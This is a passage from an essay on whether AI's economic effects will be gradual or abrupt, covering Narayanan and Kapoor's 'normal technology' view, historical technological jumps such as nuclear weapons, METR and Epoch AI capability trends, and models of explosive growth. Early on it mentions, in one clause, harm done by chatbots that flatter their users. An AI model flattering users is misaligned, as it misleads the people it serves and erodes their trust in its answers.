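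That proposal directly addresses one of Narayanan's barriers, the tacit knowledge that doctors, lawyers and other professionals have never written down. It does less about the others. A new medical treatment often requires trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. AI may design a better trial, but researchers still have to wait for patients to get better or worse. Some regulations also forbid AI systems from doing work they could do.

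Narayanan also argues that people should not let AI take over management. He thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI had good aims, and that policy can prevent it. He is hoping that people will choose to keep control, but a company that hands management to AI may grow at the expense of those that don't.

AI could therefore shorten the planning, training and software writing that adaptation requires, but it will probably do less to shorten the parts that depend on trust, law or the human body. The history of electricity is a better guide to what has to change than to how long the changes will take.

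### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor had already insisted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that a normal technology need not be predictable. They pointed to AI companions and to the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, which had surprised most observers.

In 2026 they became more explicit about when their argument would no longer apply. The original essay rejected a "fast takeoff" outright. In July, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems building their own successors. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

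He also agreed, in one sense, with people who say that artificial general intelligence has already arrived. He thought existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, because the remaining barriers lie outside the laboratory. His view is therefore consistent with rapid progress in AI's abilities, but this makes it hard to test until the economy either changes quickly or fails to.

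In May, the journalist Derek Thompson raised a different problem. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that its effects on jobs had so far been slow, citing average economic growth and low unemployment, but he was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never relied on slow adoption to rule out misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They rely instead on society's ability to build defences. Their claim that AI's effects won't be sudden therefore applies to jobs and output, and some of its harms could come quickly even if they are right about both.

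By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were treating the delays partly as a problem to solve. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects and how institutions should respond. They still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of those effects more than AI's abilities do. But they criticise people who only point out that clinical trials are slow, and they want to know whether drug testing could become faster. If such reforms succeed, adaptation could take less time than it did with electricity.

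The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether the slow start will last. Average growth and steady employment fit both a change that stays slow for decades and one that starts slowly and then accelerates. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted in May, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore normal. The objection is sound as far as uniqueness is concerned, since the use of fire spread over hundreds of thousands of years and that slowness doesn't make fire similar to other technologies.

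### Daily life from 1870 to 1970

The writer Freddie deBoer also thinks that people exaggerate how special the present is. In deBoer's *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, he argues that the century after 1870 changed everyday life far more than the half-century that followed. He relies on the economist Robert Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, and asks readers to imagine one American travelling from the 1910s to 1960 and another from 1960 to 2010. These are some of his figures:

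| | 1910s | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the first year of life, per 1,000 births | About 150 | 26 | 6 |
| Men's life expectancy | 45 to 50 | Over 65 | 76.2 |
| Women's life expectancy | 50 to 55 | About 73 | 81 |
| Households with a telephone | 10% | 90% | Nearly all |
| Households with electricity | Few | The vast majority | Nearly all |

The first traveller would also find flush toilets, refrigerators, antibiotics and motorways. The second would find better versions of things they already had, although computers and the internet would be new. deBoer attributes most of the earlier transformation to cheap fossil fuels, which powered generating stations, cars and planes and were used to make fertiliser. Electricity was thus only one of several changes.

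His measures favour the earlier period to some extent. Infant deaths fell by 124 per 1,000 births between the 1910s and 1960 and by only 20 in the next 50 years, so the first fall saved far more lives. But the percentage falls are close, at about 83% and 77%. He acknowledges that other figures in the table had reached a ceiling, since a home that already has electricity can't get it again. A technology that met different needs would not run into those ceilings.

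The argument works well against charts that project progress along a smooth exponential curve. If the pace has already slowed once, nobody can assume it will keep increasing. The argument also weakens the claim that AI is unique, because it describes a very large change that one person could have seen in a long lifetime.

deBoer goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, however, and doubts the size of AI's effects as well. He expects AI to improve people's lives, but not to divide them into a before and an after. (He has a separate argument, from probability, that any given generation is more likely to live in ordinary times.) A slowdown after 1970 is weak evidence for this, since it happened mostly without the technology in question. By his own test, AI will match the earlier period if a visitor from 2010 finds the homes, hospitals and roads of 2060 as strange as a visitor from 1910 would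 have found those of 1960.

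## Nuclear weapons and the record of sudden technological jumps

Fire, farming, steam and electricity all took decades or far longer to change how people lived. The atomic bomb is the usual example of a technology that had its effect faster. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb on 6 August 1945, less than seven years later.

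Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of its own weight. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, this rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years of chemical explosives. The first nuclear weapons scored about 4,500. On these rounded figures, the old trend doubled every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 doublings:

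11.1 × 500 = about 5,600 years of earlier progress

Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. Other reasonable ways of drawing that trend still give more than 3,000 years.

Some physicists foresaw the bomb. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to plan for international control. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago asked the American government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. Einstein's letter helped start the American project, but the attempts at restraint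 failed. In MacAskill's terms, the period was pivotal, and for a few people it was also influential.

### What changed more slowly

The atomic bomb took more than a decade to change relations between the great powers in the way people now associate with it. By the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, the United States had built only nine bombs and exploded five of them. Its arsenal passed 30,000 in the 1960s. Aircraft remained the fastest way to deliver a bomb across an ocean until August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental missile. The missile cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate even after a surprise attack, to the late 1950s.

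The bomb also did not make explosive energy clearly cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an extra atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Dividing the cost of the whole wartime project among the nine bombs raises that figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the atomic bomb, because the TNT price excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

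Conventional bombs could also destroy cities. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people, a toll comparable to that of Hiroshima, where one plane dropped one bomb. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) points out that planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried, so the full cost of an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the price of explosive energy.

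The bomb therefore suddenly increased explosive energy per kilogram and probably suddenly reduced the number of planes needed to destroy a city, but it is not clear that it suddenly increased explosive energy per dollar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it at the lowest of their three levels of transformative change. Some philosophers give it far more weight, as the start of a "time of perils" in which humanity can destroy itself.

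The jump was so large partly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and partly because people understood the possibility so late. Engineers normally build something when it first becomes worth the cost, so the first version is only a little better than what it replaces. But the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as its scientists realised it was feasible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers from this that the bomb was already worth building when they discovered it was possible.

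### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts looked for other sudden technological jumps by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. This produced about 90 suggestions. Its researchers kept the trends for which they could find data, and had examined 38 by 2020. They acknowledge in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that this method heavily favours trends with large jumps.

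To compare jumps in such different things as ships and superconductors, they convert each one into years of earlier progress. In their example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 = 100 years of progress

100 − 5 years that actually passed = a 95-year jump

They call a jump of more than ten years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. They call a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend and isn't just another irregular point in patchy data. Ten events passed both tests.

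| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | From about 13 to 62.5 metres |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | From over a week to hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Much faster again |
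| Paris Gun, First World War | Highest altitude reached | From about 1 to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly double |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | From about 2 to 4,500 times TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | From about 14 hours to 24 minutes, Moscow to New York |
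| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve a researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing along a straight line or at a steady percentage rate. But a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, fits the sizes of British warships better. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

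A large jump is not always an important one. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cable. People took nearly 4,000 years to build anything taller than the pyramids. But some famous inventions hardly show up as jumps. Grace reports no jump from penicillin in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast. American cotton production grew at the same rapid rate before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The clearest effect of printing was faster growth in the number of books.

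Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Four of the ten large jumps were in speed across the Atlantic. Most came after 1800, though better records may explain that.

Another pattern may matter more for AI. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds generally, a jump is a warning that further fast progress is likely. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking.

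### How common jumps are

About 32% of AI Impacts' trends had at least one large, robust jump. This can't be the rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies, including candles, condoms, radar and the roller coaster, from a Wikipedia list of histories. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He classed 12 of the possible cases as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

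Sempere's 24% is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, but it suggests that jumps are more common than AI Impacts had thought, because he didn't start from a list of technologies already suspected of jumps. An AI Impacts investigator replied to his post that AI Impacts had measured what share of strong candidates passed a detailed check, whereas Sempere had roughly measured what share of ordinary technologies would become strong candidates. The studies had eight subjects in common, and AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three of them.

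Sempere also relied on his own judgement, including for technologies without good data, and suspected that his interest in jumps made him find too many. If a stricter check confirmed 4 of his 12 big cases, they would make up 8% of the 50 technologies.

The yearly rates also differ because of when the count starts. Sempere's big jumps came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that ever have a big jump. Counting from the first mention of each technology instead gives an average wait of 1,055 years and a rate of about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts found across its trends.

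For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if there is one. He admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment. Even if he is right, a jump just as AI reaches human level is less likely, since the jump could come at any point in the field's history.

One reader of Sempere's post doubted that such studies are very useful. With enough records, someone can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly, but the reader asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan. This is a good objection to using the studies to predict how AI will feel to most people, but less of a problem for predicting whether developers and governments who watch the trends will have any warning.

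### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the main reasons to expect a jump around the time of artificial general intelligence. It found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

One argument from evolution is that humans achieve vastly more than other apes after a short period of separate evolution, so a modest improvement in a mind might bring an enormous gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or industry. Developers who do aim at such abilities should be able to first build useful systems somewhat below human level. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains.

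Others suspect that intelligence depends on one simple method that somebody will discover all at once. But people have discovered many simple things, and few of those discoveries caused jumps.

AI is also easy to copy, so the first human-level system could soon be running on a huge number of computers. AI Impacts answers that each copy would replace software that was only slightly worse. That has described the industry well so far, with companies releasing a somewhat better model every few months to people who already use the last one. It would stop being true if a company kept its best systems to itself for a long time and then released one far ahead of anything people had used. (The group also considers feedback from AI that improves AI, and finds it unpersuasive without evidence that the loop would be unusually fast.)

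The argument from thresholds is the hardest to dismiss. A boat that improves steadily may still reach the next island for the first time on a particular day. An AI system slightly worse than a human worker might be worth little, and one slightly better might be worth a great deal. AI Impacts makes two replies. First, humans vary in skill and do many different tasks, so there is no single point at which AI becomes competitive. Second, if people expect a large reward beyond a threshold, they will spend heavily to reach it. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as a slower one. Manufacturers will pay almost a hundred times as much to make it, so the value for money will hardly jump.

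The second reply is consistent with the first atomic bombs being poor value for money. But Grace had already noticed that the bomb is a poor example of gradual investment, because no one had earlier considered building it and rejected it as too expensive. The argument for smooth progress therefore works best when many people already understand a technology's value and are competing to develop it. AI fits that description much better than nuclear physics did in 1938.

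### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks that it completes about half the time. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled smoothly about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a revised set of tasks, and the doubling time over the whole period was the same.

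Recent progress has been faster, however. In the revised series, the doubling time since 2023 is about 4.3 months. The difference is large over a year:

2^(12 ÷ 7) = 3.3 times as long

2^(12 ÷ 4.3) = 6.9 times as long

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis of the same series, finds an even steeper rise from 2024 on. It predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget.

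The faster pace soon surprised forecasters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the older trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. According to Globaia, METR had measured about 17 hours by April, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI ability. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the index and METR's time horizons. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three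 times as fast.

By September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models. Its trend lines also make it possible to size the initial jump by AI Impacts' method. In mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the new line stood at about 137.3 points and the old one at about 132.6:

(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6 = about 0.8 years of earlier progress

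This is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires even for a moderate jump. The change in slope was more important, because at 14 points a year the models improve more than twice as fast as before. It also resembles the pattern Grace noticed, in which a jump and a faster rate arrive together.

Since then the index has stayed close to its new trend line. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and the trend for September 2026 was between 165 and 166. So AI progress by these measures has changed slope once, with a small jump, and has otherwise been fairly smooth.

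There are reasons for caution about both the acceleration and the smoothness of the trend. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models for the tasks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had little earlier data for comparison. The spacing between scores on the index also depends on statistical choices, so equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in ability.

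Years of earlier progress are also an awkward unit for measuring jumps in AI. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 40 points, which is less than seven years of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. If every improvement since GPT-4 had arrived on a single day, it would have astonished most people but still not counted as a moderate jump. The lack of a ten-year jump is therefore only weak evidence that AI's effects will arrive gradually.

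### Thresholds on smooth curves

The first transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce an abrupt result. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then their speed had kept improving until they were about four times as fast as any liner.

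Missiles passed a similar threshold. A missile that coasts through most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following the trend in rocket speed could have predicted this.

Tasks with many steps can create thresholds for AI too. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole job about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step it succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. An employer who needs four successes in five would reject the first two systems but might give the third the entire job. In practice, people can correct some of the mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt.

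Cybersecurity offers a real example of a jump in AI abilities. GPT-6 Astra was close to the trend on Epoch AI's general index, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a significant jump in its cyber abilities, enough to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it succeeded 42.4% of the time, up from 30.3% for OpenAI's previous best model. OpenAI set the threshold itself, so crossing it is weaker evidence of a jump than landing a plane in Ireland was. But there are also signs outside the laboratory. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model arrived.

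Jobs are likely to respond more slowly than cyberattacks, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, and models may also still be below the threshold for general office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An engineer in the 1950s predicting when missiles would cross the Atlantic knew the distance they had to cover, but nobody knows how many more points on the index a model would need to do an employee's job.

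## Forecasts of explosive economic growth

Because benchmark scores do not show how much AI will change the economy, some researchers study how economic growth has changed over thousands of years and ask whether AI could speed it up again. The most dramatic forecasts are of explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. The world economy takes about 23 years to double at a growth rate of about 3%. At 30%, it would double in under three years and be nearly 14 times as large after ten. AI that caused such growth would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, and the change would be abrupt.

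### Three growth modes and a possible fourth

The economist Robin Hanson divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at roughly regular intervals. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three of them to estimates of world output going back two million years. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounder figures.

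| Mode | Doubling time | Compared with the mode before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast | 10 by 2008 |

To predict the next mode, he assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as the last two:

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

15 years ÷ 250 = about 3 weeks

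Hanson's own estimate of the doubling time is even shorter, between a week and a month. That is closer to the result of his earlier paper, which treats the shift to industry as unfinished and puts industry's underlying doubling time at 6.3 years. Even if the economy doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

Hanson thinks the most likely cause of explosive growth would be machines that can do most human mental work. Farming, energy, transport and construction each make up a small share of a rich economy, so a breakthrough in any one of them has a limited effect. Wages, by contrast, account for about two-thirds of income. He expected the machines to be computer copies of human brains, but his argument requires only that they replace labour cheaply.

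Hanson does not count fire as the start of a new growth mode. He groups it with writing, computers and plastics, as innovations much less powerful than whatever set off farming and industry. His data can't really test this, though, because he has only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, for about 2 million BC and 750,000 BC. If fire made the population grow faster for a time, the series would not show it.

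Two speed-ups are very little to generalise from and a poor guide to timing. If each mode lasts for about as many doublings as foraging and farming did, the next mode was overdue in 2008. If the better comparison is with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, the next mode should come by about 2075. When Hanson tested his models using only data up to 1900, one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the model he prefers predicted 22-fold.

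The theory gives limited support to the claim that AI is unique. AI would cause at least the third transition of this kind, or perhaps the fifth if we count two speculative ones that predate humans. But Hanson expects such fast growth to reach physical limits within a few decades, so few or no transitions might follow the one AI causes.

### Hyperbolic growth

Other researchers see a single accelerating curve rather than Hanson's separate modes. Davidson cites estimates that world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Simply extending the pattern would give 30% growth within decades.

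Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. In ordinary exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same as the economy gets larger. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size of the economy. If *Y* is output and *a* and *b* are positive constants:

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*. With *b* = 0 the rate never changes. With *b* = 0.5, each doubling of output raises the rate by about 41%, so the next doubling comes sooner. The doublings get closer together so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time. Solving the equation shows that output becomes infinite after 1/(*b* × *g*) years, where *g* is today's growth rate. For growth of 3% and *b* = 0.5:

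1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03) = about 67 years

Most of the change comes at the end.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 |
| 67 | Infinite | Infinite |

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the last row marks the point by which the equation must have stopped describing the world. The equation assumes, for example, that every improvement spreads instantly and that energy and materials never run short. A 1960 forecast of world population shows why such dates should not be taken literally. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently choosing the exact day as a joke. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and has since fallen by about half, and the forecast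 date passed last month.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) made a more careful attempt, using world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His data start with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, for a total output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. He added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation to represent events such as plagues and wars, then ran the fitted model 10,000 times. He put the median date at which output becomes infinite at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

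Roodman checked how well the model would have predicted history as it went along. With data only up to 1700, it put output in 1820 well below the real figure, which was higher than in about 95% of its simulated histories. It was too low again for 1870 and 1913, and too high for every date since 1990. The simple formula gives an idea of how far the model has drifted from recent experience. If *b* is 0.5 and infinity was 28 years away in 2019, growth should have been:

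1 ÷ (0.5 × 28) = about 7% a year

That is more than double the actual rate. The calculation leaves out the random shocks, but it suggests that 2047 is early partly because the model predicts an acceleration that hasn't happened.

Roodman doesn't treat the date as a forecast. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, output rose sharply and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, so a disaster is possible as well as a boom.

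### What the early data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration. He examined the evidence for the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy since farming began. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and a single jump fits the evidence at least as well.

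The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted part of this in a reply. Growth seems to have been faster between AD 1 and 1500 than before, but a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could erase the difference, and real errors may be larger. He put more weight on the period after 1500, when records are better. Growth kept accelerating for centuries, which a few modes with fixed growth rates fit badly. A series of modes also has more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

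Garfinkel's criticism is convincing for the period before 1500, and it removes most of the support for a date such as 2047. It does less to rule out another speed-up. Hanson describes history as a series of separate jumps, yet he forecasts faster growth than anyone else. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* observes that if industry was a new mode of growth, people can still ask whether another will follow. But if growth did not speed up steadily by itself, a forecast of explosive growth needs to explain what would cause it.

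### People, ideas and AI workers

The usual explanation starts with the fact that many people can use an idea at once. Two farmers can't use the same plough at the same time, but they can both use the same design. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which "receives light without darkening me". (Jefferson added that nature had made ideas "like fire".)

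Roodman shows why this matters with a simple economy that starts with one unit of inputs (workers, machines and skills) and one unit of technology. Output equals inputs multiplied by technology, and each generation invests enough to increase both by the amount of output.

| Generation | Inputs | Technology | Output | Growth since the last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
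| First | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 36 | 9 times |
| Third | 42 | 42 | 1,764 | 49 times |

If the level of technology stayed at one, output would just double every generation. Growth accelerates because better technology makes all inputs more productive, including the new ones.

For most of history, this loop worked through population growth. More output meant more food, which let more people survive, and more people had more ideas about how to raise output. Kremer found some evidence for this loop by comparing five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. Davidson points out other explanations, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate.

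The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output raised incomes instead of adding people. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson thinks a growing population most likely sustained this growth by supplying more researchers, who were needed because each further improvement took more work. If so, growth should slow as population growth does, and he considers stagnation highly plausible too.

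AI could restore the loop by replacing the missing people. More output would fund more AI workers, who would have more ideas and raise output again. Factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise and educate children, so this loop could run faster than the old one. Davidson finds that in most standard growth models, growth becomes explosive once machines can substitute very well for people in both production and research. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

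Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in 2023. They put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The overall chance is lower because developers may not build such AI.

Newer models examine which kinds of automation would be enough to produce explosive growth. In a review of earlier research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other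 fields. Growth became infinite within six years. Like Roodman's date, this result can't be literally true, but it shows a very strong tendency for growth to accelerate.

Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil et al., 2025) also includes the cost of the computers. In the model, investment in AI allows more tasks to be automated, which raises output and pays for more investment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that companies can afford to keep investing only if AI earns enough to cover the rising cost, so disappointing returns could stop this loop early.

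The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that results like these follow almost automatically from the assumptions. When AI replaces all labour, output depends only on things that investment can increase. If doubling all of them more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit, but if output falls even slightly short of doubling, growth eventually slows. A small change in one number is therefore enough to change the forecast from explosive to ordinary growth.

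This is a good reason not to trust the models' dates. But Davidson notes that steady growth has a worse version of the same problem, because in most models it requires the number to have exactly the right value. Ideas give some reason to expect the number to be above the dividing line, but they are getting harder to find, which is a reason to expect it to be below. The equations allow both, so economists will have to settle this with evidence about research.

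### Weak links

Stanford growth economist Charles Jones thinks the loop will take much longer to have an effect. In a remark quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he points out that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, and the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

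Jones explains this with the idea of weak links. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however well its other parts worked. Most products similarly depend on many tasks, and the slowest or worst of them limits the result. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

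A calculation like the earlier one about programming shows how much this matters. If AI does a share *s* of all work instantly and for free, and people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of work automated | Output (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Infinitely productive machines doing half of all work would therefore only double output. This supports Jones's view that growth won't speed up much until AI can do the vast majority of tasks. But the table also shows that automating the last few tasks adds the most output. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by ten. If that took 50 years, the economy would grow by about 4.7% a year, and if it took five, by about 58%. Weak links can therefore delay an explosion and also make it more abrupt.

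The main disagreement is over how fast automation will spread. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at particular tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Moving a task from people to machines therefore brings a lasting benefit. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, reports that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth.

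Their forecasts for AI vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario. The post itself forecasts at least 30% by then, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner. Someone can therefore accept the theory of weak links and still expect very fast growth.

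Physical work is the most likely bottleneck to explosive growth. Handling objects and moving around a cluttered room are easy for people but have been hard to automate, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines when this would keep human labour necessary. If computing power is limited, it can be enough that physical tasks are expensive to automate. If computing power keeps growing without limit, at least one essential task must be impossible to automate. That condition is demanding, so physical work seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it.

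Research has a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* notes that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a million AI researchers may not be able to divide the work usefully. Epoch AI still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion.

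Limited energy, land and materials rule out infinite output, but they matter less to whether the economy could grow by 30% a year for a decade, which would make it about 14 times its present size. It is harder to say how quickly people or robots could build the necessary power stations, mines and factories.

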